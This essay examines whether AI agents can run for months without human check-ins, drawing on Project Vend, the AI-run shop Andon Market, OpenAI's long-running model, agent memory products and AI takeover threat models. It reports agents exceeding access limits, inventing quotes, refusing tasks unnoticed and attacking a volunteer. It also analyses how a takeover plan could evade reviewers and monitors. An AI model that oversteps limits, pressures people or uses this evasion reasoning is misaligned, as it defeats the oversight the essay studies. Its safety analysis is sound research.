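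Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. These results are also out of date, since much stronger models have come out in 2026. In the second phase, Claudius still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered goods, stocked the shelves and helped it out of awkward situations with customers. Anthropic also gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it had to check with a person before every purchase.

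Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar division of labour at seven vending machines in company offices. The agents made all the business decisions, but could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking.

Anthropic tried to replace some of the human supervision with a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic says Cash had blind spots because it used the same underlying model as Claudius. This is a real example of how a monitor can be weaker when it resembles the agent it checks.

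The two agents could also distract each other from work. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Cash had talked all night and drifted from business into "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions. These conversations did little harm because someone noticed them the next day, but if nobody had checked for a month, the agents might have wasted weeks.

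In another case, Claudius and Cash were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, until an employee told them that American law bans onion futures. Someone reviewing their work monthly might have found the contract only after they had made it.

### A shop and a café

On 1 April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire, though Andon Labs formally employs the staff. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and plans the shifts.

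It was instructed to make a profit but hasn't. After about five months, just over $60,000 was left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts both revenue and the cost of the AI at about $20,000. If the budget had covered the AI and five months' rent, only about $2,500 of the money spent would have gone to stock and wages. The lab is therefore probably paying some of the costs separately, which would make the shop's losses larger than its balance suggests.

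The founders say they monitor every interaction. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff, who have had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, claims that most daily decisions happen without human input and that the agent asks a "Board" when it gets stuck. But a clerk quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

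Luna's clearest long-run failure was losing track of an attendance policy it had written. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that one worker meanwhile arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it, months later, to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

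Accounts differ on how lenient Luna had been. Stan mentions months of warnings and extra training, while etailment counts 27 late arrivals without a warning, some possibly by other workers. The policy was still in Luna's memory, but Luna didn't look for it until somebody asked. A stronger model didn't immediately solve the problem. In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna recorded "no issue".

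Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asks a clerk to remove it. The clerk can ignore the request, so the mistake does almost no harm. A similar mistake about a supplier's prices could do much more harm if no employee saw the result.

Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm. An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, manages it while human baristas make the coffee (The Washington Times, 2026). In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove (Willison, 2026). When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas noticed these mistakes at once. Staff in a shop or café keep checking an agent's decisions as they do their jobs, even if no manager has asked them to.

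The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, lets the public watch several agents work together. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. In their first month they raised about $2,000 for charity. But they worked for only a few hours a day, and viewers could message them, so the project did not test whether agents can work for a month continuously or without human contact.

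### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. While pursuing its users' goals, the model sometimes went beyond OpenAI's limits on what it could access and do. Earlier models had usually given up when they reached such a limit.

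OpenAI hadn't seen this behaviour in its tests before deployment, so it paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

The largest change was a monitor that follows each run and can pause it. Checking actions one at a time can miss a plan whose steps each look harmless, so the monitor assesses what the steps are leading to. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

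Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The replays weren't exact, because the model doesn't always respond the same way to the same situation. OpenAI also reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but that is a short record for a model meant to run for weeks, and OpenAI was assessing its own model.

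### Which failures a check-in would catch

Chen and colleagues list ways agents already fail in tasks lasting hours, such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done and drifting from the goal. These failures have more time to do damage in longer runs, but some are much easier for a person to catch than others.

A forgotten goal or rule can be very easy to fix. A question was enough for Luna to find its attendance policy, and a manager who asked every Friday which rules applied that week might have prevented months of lateness. False beliefs are harder to fix, because the agent may repeat the mistake after someone corrects it. The Salesforce agent had a similar problem when its written rule didn't stop workers from finishing early. In such cases, a check-in helps only if it leads to a lasting change in the agent's notes, tools or permissions.

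The best reason to check on agents early is that their errors can compound. Claudius and Cash encouraged each other's drift, so a few odd messages became a whole night of them. The Salesforce agent's reviewers were useful partly because they read its plans before it used computing time on them.

An agent that pursues its goal too persistently can look successful at every review. An owner who checked only the bank balance would have been pleased with Opus 5, which had the highest average of the three competitors. The owner would have discovered the invented quotes and broken agreements only by reading its messages. OpenAI's model likewise caused trouble by continuing when earlier models would have stopped.

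Better models will probably forget less, but they may also become better at getting around obstacles. These problems overlap because an agent that forgets its limits while still pursuing its goal will tend to overstep them. That may be why training OpenAI's model to remember instructions also kept it aligned for longer. If this kind of training works well, companies will have less reason to check their agents often. If it doesn't, reviewers will need to check how an agent got its results as well as the results themselves, which takes longer.

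### A real month alone

The amount of supervision in these trials doesn't show how much the agents needed. Andon Labs watches Luna closely to learn from the experiment, and it may have let the lateness continue for months to see what Luna would do. But when Andon Labs stepped in over employment law, and Anthropic's staff over the onion contract, they were dealing with real mistakes.

The trials also don't show how much worse an agent does when people check on it less. Measuring that would require giving the same agent the same goal several times, with daily, weekly, monthly or no check-ins. Vending-Bench would be a cheap place to start, because a person could advise some of the agents once a simulated month and leave the others alone. A real business would better test how an agent handles waiting and unexpected events, but a trial of several months would cost far more and give only one result.

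Andon Labs may soon learn more about demand from Pion, a platform it announced in September 2026 that lets customers hand a business over to persistent agents with access to email, banking and other tools. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list, so it isn't yet evidence that companies will pay for months of unsupervised work. The evidence would be stronger if customers kept paying for it after they stopped checking what their agents did.

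## What memory and continual learning products add

The Salesforce agent lost its working context 47 times in ten days and resumed each time, because the software around it kept its notes and restarted it. Companies now sell this kind of software ready-made, and some advertise agents that last for months. These products are good at getting an agent through a long wait, but do much less to ensure that it acts sensibly afterward.

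*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that keeps a manufacturer supplied with parts. When a part runs low, the agent asks suppliers for prices and picks one of them. If the procurement manager agrees to the price, the agent orders the part and follows the delivery. The manager might take two days to answer, and the goods might take three weeks to arrive. Prakash notes that by "long-horizon" he doesn't mean that an agent can work for a long time without interruption, and in his example a person approves every order.

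### How an agent outlives its context window

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The agent's software has to send all the text the model needs with every call, and that text must fit in the model's context window. By June, a purchasing agent that started in January will have far more emails than fit, so the software has to choose which ones to send.

Cloudflare lists three ways to shrink a long history: keep only the latest messages, replace older ones with a summary, or keep those that contain decisions and approvals and drop the rest. Keeping only the latest messages would eventually lose a discount that a supplier offered in January. The other two might keep it, but only if the software can identify in advance that it will matter. The original messages can stay in a database, so the loss needn't be permanent, but the agent won't search there unless it has some sign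 that something is missing.

The agent can also write notes to files. In a later session, it searches them for entries related to the current job and adds those to the model's context. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product that uses files partly so that developers can export them and control what an agent retains. Some notes are procedures, which developers call *skills*. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that covers planning, the order of tool use, checks along the way and recovery from errors. The purchasing agent might have one for comparing quotes in different currencies.

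An agent doesn't need to run between jobs. Cloudflare says a long-running agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". A scheduled alarm, an email or a web request wakes the agent, and the platform loads its saved state. The agent handles the event and goes back to sleep. If suppliers take three days to send quotes, an order in Prakash's example lasts 26 days. The agent might work for 20 minutes, or about 0.05% of that time. A company with 10,000 such agents would have only about five running at any moment, and on Cloudflare's platform the sleeping ones use no computing time. Keeping an agent in service for months is therefore cheap, which helps to explain why so many vendors offer it.

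When an agent resumes after a pause, it has to work out what it was doing. It can reread the whole history, which is slow and expensive, or read a short note it left before pausing. Cloudflare considers a written plan the most robust option. If the plan shows that the agent has finished step three of seven and was waiting for a quote, the agent can continue from there. A person can also read and approve the plan before the agent starts.

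*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jobs that end when the agent delivers its result from jobs for which it stays responsible through later stages and events. Buying parts is a job of the second kind. After three weeks the agent has to know which orders are still open, and a summary that drops an order number could prevent it from chasing a late delivery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary can lose this kind of detail and still score well on general tests of recall.

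### Resuming after a crash

Cloudflare's *Durable execution* reports that code updates and restarts interrupt agents on Cloudflare's platform once or twice a day, or 30 to 60 times a month. Durable execution lets an agent continue after these interruptions. The software records the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again, skips the steps that already have a result and rebuilds the agent's state from the record. tianpan.co's *Durable Agents* (2026) reports that LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Managed Agents all had some form of durable execution by April 2026.

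The record can't cover everything. Suppose the agent sends an order and the system crashes before recording the supplier's reply. When the program restarts, it finds no result for that step and sends the order again. Engineers usually deal with this by attaching an identifier to each request so that the supplier's system can recognise the repeat and ignore it, but a supplier who takes orders by email may not notice the duplicate.

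Durable execution also preserves bad decisions, an instance of Prakash's general point that durable isn't the same as correct. If the model misreads a price of £40 per hundred bolts as £40 per bolt and rejects the cheapest supplier, the software stores that choice and doesn't query the model again.

Things can also change while the agent waits. Prakash's supplier might raise the price after the agent has placed the order, ask a question, or not answer at all. The software can wake the agent when a message arrives or a deadline passes, but the model has to decide what to do. If the factory stops making the product that needs the part and nobody tells the purchasing system, nothing will wake the agent.

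The agent's own code may change too. According to Akka's *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?*, a three-day wait spans several software releases in most organisations. Restate, which sells durable-execution software, holds that a paused agent should resume on the same version of its code, because a new version might order its steps differently and match old results to the wrong ones. But an order begun in March could then finish in April under purchasing rules that the company has since replaced.

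### Notes or new weights

An agent can learn from experience in two ways. It can accumulate notes and skills, which change what the model reads, or its developer can train the model further, which changes the model's weights. People use "continual learning" for both.

Changing the weights can make a model forget. Suppose a very simple model predicts a delivery charge by multiplying the parcel's weight in kilograms by a single number *w*. One haulier charges £2 per kilogram, so training on its invoices gives *w* = 2. If the company then trains the model only on the invoices of a second haulier, which charges £3, *w* becomes 3 and the model's estimates for the first haulier are 50% too high. The developer could penalise the model for moving away from what it already knew, by minimising

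(*w* − 3)² + *μ*(*w* − 2)²,

where *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. The best value is then

*w* = (3 + 2*μ*) / (1 + *μ*).

With *μ* = 1, *w* is 2.5 and the model is wrong about both hauliers. A real model has billions of weights and can usually store both prices, but it is hard to predict which existing abilities new training will disturb. Developers reduce the problem by mixing old examples into the new training, or by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

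Notes avoid this problem and are easier to manage. A manager can open a file, find the sentence about a supplier and delete it, but nobody can do that with a model's weights. A vendor can also give every customer the same model with different notes.

Notes also drift. Suppose the purchasing agent has stored 200 facts about its suppliers, and each goes out of date about once a year on average. If the agent never rechecks them, about 16 will be wrong after a month and 79 after six months. Ding and colleagues point out that an old summary can override newer evidence simply because the search ranks it higher. They also describe how a false note from one ordinary exchange can do harm much later. For example, a supplier might falsely claim in an email that the company has approved it for orders of up to £50,000. If the agent saves this as a fact, it may act on it months later, when no one remembers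 the email.

### What the memory products have achieved

Anthropic added memory to Managed Agents, its service for running agents, in April 2026 and a feature called *dreaming* in May, according to the unofficial guide *Claude Managed Agents*. With dreaming, the model reviews its logs between sessions, corrects its notes and works out rules for next time. In August, Claude began to share memories between ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can also remember details from earlier conversations.

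Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) identifies the main difficulty as deciding what to remember before knowing what comes next. In one of its tests, two models played the video game Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, wrote 413 files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 wrote ten files and won four. Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, whereas Fable 5 concentrated on strategies and tested rules. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so the comparison can't show that shorter notes caused the better result.

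Another Pokémon test is more relevant to long unsupervised work. The model noted the wrong location for a building and kept getting lost. In the runs where it could compare its notes with its logs between sessions, it found the mistake, corrected the note and reached the next town. Without the correction, it went back and forth and never arrived. So an agent can sometimes fix a false belief without a person. This worked because the logs contained the right answer. If a supplier changes its terms without telling the agent, the agent's logs won't contain the new terms.

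IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明* reports Anthropic's results on CL-Bench, a benchmark for continual learning. On a task of answering questions about a database, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without. If a perfect score is 1, memory closed about 53% of the gap between the score without memory and a perfect score. The result for the smaller Sonnet 5.5 was almost the same.

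*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) had reported weaker results for memory in June. Across six domains, the best system scored only 25.4% on the benchmark's normalised scale. On most tasks, leaving earlier experience in the context window worked better than a dedicated memory system. Stored information often made agents worse, because they generalised from it wrongly or relied on outdated beliefs. Anthropic's newer models may have solved some of these problems, but its figures cover one task and come from tests of its own product.

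Anthropic also tested whether dreaming could organise a company's records. Over 128 sessions, the model turned about 350,000 internal documents from the software company Stainless into a wiki. Its score on a 25-question test rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128. When the model had both the wiki and a search tool, the overall score rose only from 54% to 61%. If this came from the same 25 questions, the gain was fewer than two extra correct answers. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással“ kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports a clearer gain on documents about mergers, where the model answered 87% of questions correctly with its wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly. It also reports that organising the memory takes a lot of computing power.

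Customers' results are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the legal AI company Harvey reports that dreaming raised its agents' completion rates about sixfold in its own tests. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents completed at most about 17% of those tasks before. They apparently learned how to work around awkward file types, for example, which is useful, but managing a legal case for months requires much more.

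These tests all measure whether an agent gets better at finding information or repeating a kind of task, not whether it can pursue a goal for months while the facts in its notes change.

### What vendors mean by months

Scale AI's *Agentex Tutorial* presents workflows that can last for months, with an agent that "knows when to ask for help". Restate's example of a long wait is an approval that takes a month. In both cases, the agent lasts this long partly because it is waiting for a person.

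In Bronsdon (2026), *The Infrastructure Behind Agents That Run for Months*, Tony Holdstock-Brown, the head of the infrastructure company Inngest, counts an agent as long-running if it stays in service for months and gathers its own context. His definition covers how long the agent is deployed but not how often anyone checks it. Inngest sponsors the podcast on which he gave this definition.

Holdstock-Brown also argues that companies should monitor agents by their outcomes. Software can track the outcome of every run, whereas an AI model that judges each run is expensive and may share the agent's weights. For a purchasing agent, the outcomes would be whether the goods arrived on time and at the agreed price. Checking these would catch many mistakes cheaply, though often three weeks late. It would miss an order for a part the factory no longer needs if the part arrived on time and at the agreed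 price.

Products for individuals also keep people involved. In October 2026, Anthropic began a trial of Claude Duet, an assistant that keeps working after the user leaves. According to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, Duet asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes data. A purchasing agent with these rules would need a person at nearly every important step. Later that month, Anthropic removed the five-hour usage limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, leaving only a weekly one. Some customers evidently want agents that can work past five hours, but that is far from wanting them to work alone for a month.

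Some vendors sell the finished work instead of the agent. The Business Times' *The problem when your software supplier starts doing your job, too* describes Superunit, whose agents check a job applicant's employment history by calling former employers. The customer pays only if the agents confirm the details. Nobody at the customer's office supervises the agents, so they may work for years without a check-in from the customer. Superunit has to decide how closely to watch them, and it has some reason to watch them because it isn't paid when they fail.

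### Taking people out of purchasing

Suppose the purchasing agent manages 100 parts and reorders each one monthly. Each order lasts 26 days and the agent might stay in service for years. But the manager approves about five orders every working day, so the agent rarely goes longer than a weekend without a check-in.

If the company stopped checking the agent for three months, some of the system would work as before and some wouldn't:

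| | What people do now | With nobody checking |
|---|---|---|
| Saved state, timers and waking | Very little | Would work as before |
| Notes and summaries | Correct mistakes and mention changes | Would contain more and more outdated entries |
| Choice of supplier and price | Approve or refuse | The agent would have to decide alone |
| Authority to buy | Renew or withdraw it | Could outlast the reason for granting it |
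| Software updates | Test them and look after open orders | Could change the agent's behaviour halfway through an order |

The manager catches more than bad prices. They may know from a meeting that the factory will stop making a product in March, notice that an order for washers costs more than the machine they go into, or recognise a supplier whose last delivery was unusable. None of this has to be in the agent's notes, because the manager brings it to the conversation. Suppliers' staff can help too, for example by asking whether the agent meant to order 10,000 valves, but they can't stop the agent, so this isn't a check-in. A supplier with excess stock may also prefer not to ask.

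Companies could replace some of this help with software. The agent could read the production plan every morning, and a spending limit could block an order for far too many valves. But somebody has to check that these safeguards are still there after each update. Wee's *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* gives the example of an agent that may place orders of up to £50,000 with approved suppliers. It checks a live register of suppliers before every order. Then an update meant to reduce delays lets it use the approval status from when each supplier first signed up. Months later, the company removes a supplier that has failed its checks, but the agent still sends that supplier a £40,000 order.

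The update in Wee's example passes its technical review, and the agent's account, credentials and spending limit stay the same. Wee argues that an agent's authority should depend on the last arrangement the business approved, and that for important uses the business should list which changes need a new approval. A company that followed this advice would check in whenever something important changed, however reliable the agent had been. That would probably happen more than once over three months of new models, tools and rules.

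The manager's approval also costs money. Suppose the factory uses £500 worth of a part every day and orders £15,000 worth each month. Five minutes of the manager's time costs £5. The two-day wait means the factory has to keep an extra £1,000 of the part in stock, which adds about £8 per order at 10% a year. The approval therefore costs about £13 and pays for itself if it prevents one completely wasted order in about 1,100. If the factory spends only £150 a month on a part, the extra stock adds about 8p per order, so the approval costs just over £5 and pays for itself only if it prevents one wasted order in about 30.

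A sensible company would therefore keep requiring human approval for large orders but not for small ones. An agent that bought only bolts and washers might go for months without needing approval, but each of its orders would be a separate short decision, like the invoice agent's work. The decisions that depend on each other over months, such as moving the factory's main parts to a cheaper supplier, are also the ones with the most money at stake.

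Companies can also reduce delays without dropping the approval. According to Airbyte, Coupa's purchasing software can send a slow manager repeated reminders and then pass the request to someone else. If this cuts the average wait from two days to two hours, the company gets most of the benefit of dropping the approval while keeping the check-in.

### How much of the ability customers are already paying for

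Little of the software that keeps the purchasing agent running depends on the manager. In Cloudflare's simpler design, developers have to build any human approval step themselves, so a customer who doesn't want check-ins can leave it out. Buyers have already paid for agents that can wait for months, survive restarts and keep their notes, although most of these buyers want people involved.

Methods for judging when those notes have stopped being true are much less developed. Dou and colleagues use the term *lifecycle tasks* for work an agent does on its own memory and procedures so that later jobs go better. This includes telling an exception from a lasting change. If a supplier fails to answer once, the agent should probably try again, but if every supplier stops answering after the company changes its email system, something is wrong with the procedure. Dreaming is an early commercial example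 of a lifecycle task. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on persistent agents and found that researchers have focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. The ability to undo the effects of a bad entry was the rarest in their review.

Better notes would also help customers who check their agents every day, so vendors have good reason to work on them. Agents may well learn to keep a memory accurate for months as a by-product of this work, much as skills from short training runs may carry over to longer jobs. Vendors have less reason to test how an agent performs when nobody checks it for three months, because few of their customers plan to leave one alone that long.

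Approvals could supply some of the evidence. Each order a manager refuses is one the agent would have placed alone, and each approval counts in the agent's favour. To be 95% confident that fewer than one order in 1,100 would be wasted, a company would need about 3,300 approvals in a row, which would take one agent almost three years. A vendor with 1,000 similar customers could collect that many in about a day. The record would be much weaker evidence if managers approved orders without reading them. It would also cover only single orders, so a company would still have to let an agent try to cut a factory's purchasing costs over a year to learn whether it could.

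## Whether an AI takeover would need months without check-ins

Some takeover scenarios assume an AI that pursues a plan for months. Even if companies always want to see an agent's work every week or two, a plan can last for months without any single agent going unchecked for that long. Some plans might not need months at all.

### Three ways a plan could last

A harmful plan could survive for months in at least three ways:

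- A *lone agent* works on the plan while nobody looks, like the shipping agent with a worse goal.
- In a *relay*, people review every agent regularly, but the agents pass on a shared aim through their memory or messages.
- An *ownerless agent* runs outside anyone's control, because it has escaped or its owner has abandoned it or let it loose.

They need different things from the four measures of time:

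| | Lone agent | Relay | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Weeks or months | Perhaps only hours or days, if the plan splits into small parts | Weeks or months |
| Run length | Months, with waits | Hours or days | Months, with waits |
| Unsupervised interval | Months | Days | Months, since no owner checks |
| Deployment lifetime | Months | Short for each agent, but the memory must last for months | Months, without a customer to pay for it |

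Only a takeover by a lone agent depends on a customer choosing not to check on it for months. A relay of agents could carry out a takeover without that, but it would need lasting memory, which companies already buy for other reasons.

None of these measures shows how far into the future an AI's goals extend. An agent could have goals for the next decade even if its current task, such as processing an invoice, takes two minutes.

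### Why today's AIs don't seek power

An AI with almost any goal has some reason to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, because they would help it reach that goal. But a coding agent given a large job writes a list of subtasks and starts on them, without first trying to accumulate money.

One explanation is that current AIs can't stick to a plan for long enough to benefit from power, and their jobs are usually too short for power to be worth having. Someone with thirty years to reform a government might sensibly spend the first five making money, but someone with a week to organise a party wouldn't start that way.

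Suppose an agent needs *D* days to get hold of more computers, which then make it *g* times as fast. A job that would have taken *T* days now takes *D* + *T*/*g*, so the detour saves time only if

*T* > *Dg* / (*g* − 1).

If *D* is 3 and *g* is 2, the job has to be longer than six days for the detour to save time. The detour would make no sense on a two-hour job, but it would save almost a year on a two-year project.

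If this explanation is right, agents will have more reason to seek power as their jobs get longer, no matter how often people check on them. An agent on a two-year project has the same reason to want more computers whether its company reviews the work every Friday or never. The reviews affect only whether the agent could get those computers without being caught or stopped.

Some people reply that current AIs are harmless mainly because of how they learn. Models first learn from human writing, in which someone working hard on a maths problem is very rarely plotting against their employer. The same weights produce a model's quick answers and its long reasoning, so if the quick answers are benign, the long reasoning probably is too. On this view, agents could work for much longer and stay harmless, unless their training specifically favoured scheming.

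Another reply is that how long one agent stays coherent may not matter much. If a goal comes from the model's weights, every copy has it, and a copy that runs for only a week might still do something that benefits only later copies.

The evidence so far doesn't settle this. OpenAI's long-running model pushed past limits at which earlier models gave up, but it did so to achieve its users' goals. In a study of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic similarly found that the model was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Both an AI too incoherent to make plans of its own and an AI with no wish to make them would behave this way.

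### When an AI would choose such a plan

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", or seek power in ways that nobody intended. He divides them into three groups:

- *Agency*: the AI makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them and considers plans that involve going rogue.
- *Motivation*: it cares about results in the world, far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it.
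- *Incentives*: going rogue looks better to it than the best alternative.

Coherence is therefore only one of several conditions for a takeover. Carlsmith thinks people have paid too little attention to an AI's incentives to seek power. An AI might see some use in power and still not try to get it, because it would probably fail, because it dislikes what it would have to do, or because it is content with things as they are.

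An earlier version of his essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, treats the choice as roughly a calculation of expected value. Suppose the AI gives the plan a probability *p* of success, values the resulting power at *A*, and counts what it would have to do along the way as a cost *I*. Failure would cost it *F*, and carrying on as normal is worth *S*. It goes rogue if

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*,

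which means that *p* must be greater than (*S* + *F*) / (*A* − *I* + *F*). With *A* at 100, *I* at 20, *F* at 50 and *S* at 10, the AI needs a 46% chance of success.

Suppose an AI's takeover plan takes three months and works unless a reviewer notices it. If each weekly review has an independent 10% chance of catching it, the plan has a 25% chance of surviving all 13, so the AI won't try. With a single such review at the end, the plan's chance of surviving rises to 90%, and the AI will try. Frequent reviews can therefore deter an AI even if each one usually misses the plan. This is probably the best argument that short review cycles reduce the risk of takeover.

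The argument that weekly reviews would deter an AI from attempting a takeover depends on two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the AI minds failing. If *F*, which measures how much it minds, were zero, a 12.5% chance of success would be enough and the reviews wouldn't deter it. The second is that the reviews fail independently of each other. If there is a 20% chance that the reviewers can recognise this kind of plan and an 80% chance that they never will, the plan has an 80% chance of success however many reviews there are.

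The same conditions explain why months without check-ins aren't sufficient for a takeover. An agent that switches a household's energy contracts might go unchecked for a year, but it has no reason to want power and no good way to get it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for AIs whose goals extend indefinitely into the future, and thinks many useful jobs are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. But he expects some demand for longer goals, such as helping a company grow over five years. An AI could also develop very long-term concerns by accident, for example if it learned to avoid harm and counted harm in the distant future.

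### Goals that outlast the agent

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the most detailed case that a relay could arise by itself. The paper is mainly about AIs that want to do well in training and tests. An AI that cares only about the score for its current task has little reason to help other agents take over, but the paper argues that such motives may not survive months of deployment. One instance might acquire an ambitious goal by chance, because somebody gave it a very ambitious task, or because it reflected on what it wanted. The goal could then reach other instances through persistent memory or shared context.

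Ambitious goals would have an advantage in spreading, because an agent with a long-term aim benefits if other agents adopt that aim, while an agent that wants a good score today gains nothing by recruiting others. Since a goal could pass from one agent to another, no single agent would need to last for long. Redwood describes its analysis as speculative.

Tests before release might miss the problem. Suppose an agent adopts a dangerous goal in one run out of 100,000. A developer who tests 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing this, but it would happen about ten times in a million runs with customers. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (May 2026) concludes that developers can't assume an AI's motives will stay the same throughout a deployment. Of the five developers' reports it discusses, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview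 had addressed this kind of spread.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour can spread between agents. For a while, xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which Redwood attributes to a stray character trait spreading during deployment. In the cybersecurity tests described in *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, separate agents collaborated through shared files, and the summaries they used to resume work carried mistaken assumptions from one context to the next. But a strange persona or a false belief is much easier to pass on than a plan. In an earlier post, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Redwood said it knew of no clear examples of harmful values spreading through long-term memory. In May, Redwood still thought the danger quite unlikely with current AIs, because they are unreliable, bad at long-term planning and bad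 at hiding their actions. It expected these obstacles to disappear soon.

### What a relay would have to survive

A simple model from epidemiology shows how much regular reviews could help. Suppose an agent with a harmful goal passes it to another agent once every two weeks on average. If reviewers find and remove the goal after one week on average, each affected agent passes it to an average of 0.5 others, and an outbreak ends after reaching about two agents. If reviewers take four weeks, each affected agent passes it to two others on average, and the goal can keep spreading. Weekly reviews could therefore stop the spread of a goal when monthly reviews would not.

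For this to work, reviewers have to remove the goal from wherever the agents store it. If a manager restarts an agent but leaves its notes alone, the next agent will read the same notes. Redwood suggests deleting memories periodically, giving agents separate memories, repeating safety tests during deployment and using a monitor that can't see the agents' shared memory. Some of these measures would make the agents less useful. For example, a purchasing agent that lost its memory every month would forget the discount a supplier had offered in January.

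New models are another obstacle. If a company changes models every three months and each new model has a 50% chance of adopting the goal from its predecessor's notes, the goal has about a 6% chance of surviving four changes. Thousands of agents wouldn't improve these odds much, because they would probably all switch to the same new model. The odds would be better if the old model helped train the new one, as could happen in an AI laboratory.

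Repeated corrections can also make things worse. A Redwood post, with contributions from Westover and Khandelwal, describes a hypothetical agent whose memory lets it learn about new research topics for months. Its developers keep modifying it to fix misbehaviour, and judge each new version by the same unreliable tests. The post suggests that enough modifications may produce a misaligned AI that passes the tests, though not in every case. If each modification had a 2% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one would reach about 50% after 35 modifications.

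### What reviewers can recognise

Check-ins protect people only if the reviewer can recognise a harmful plan from the work they see. An accountant can spot a duplicate payment because it is wrong by itself. But if a plan is split into a thousand ordinary-looking tasks, a reviewer who sees ten of them may find nothing to object to. That is why OpenAI's monitor checks where a whole run is leading. In a relay, where work passes from one run to the next, even a whole run might not show enough of the plan for a reviewer to recognise it.

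Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers serious sabotage by an AI very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing what they do. The danger would be higher if companies routinely let models do such work with very little oversight. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also accepted that a misaligned model could in principle go many months without doing anything noticeable, but thought this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models.

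Reviewers sometimes miss things much simpler than a takeover plan, and a company can wrongly believe it checks its agents every day. Webull, an investment platform, reports that some of Anthropic's agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August report, also lists an episode in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

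According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic did a 24-hour safety review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, and monitoring during use revealed it. This supports repeated checks over a single careful one, at least for misbehaviour that people can recognise.

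### Agents without owners

A limit on what companies will buy wouldn't directly restrain an agent that no longer has an owner. An agent has already acted, on a small scale, against someone outside its owner's business. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous OpenClaw agent that offered code to a public software project. When the volunteer in charge rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This behaviour was alarming, but it was a quick response to one refusal, not a plan lasting months.

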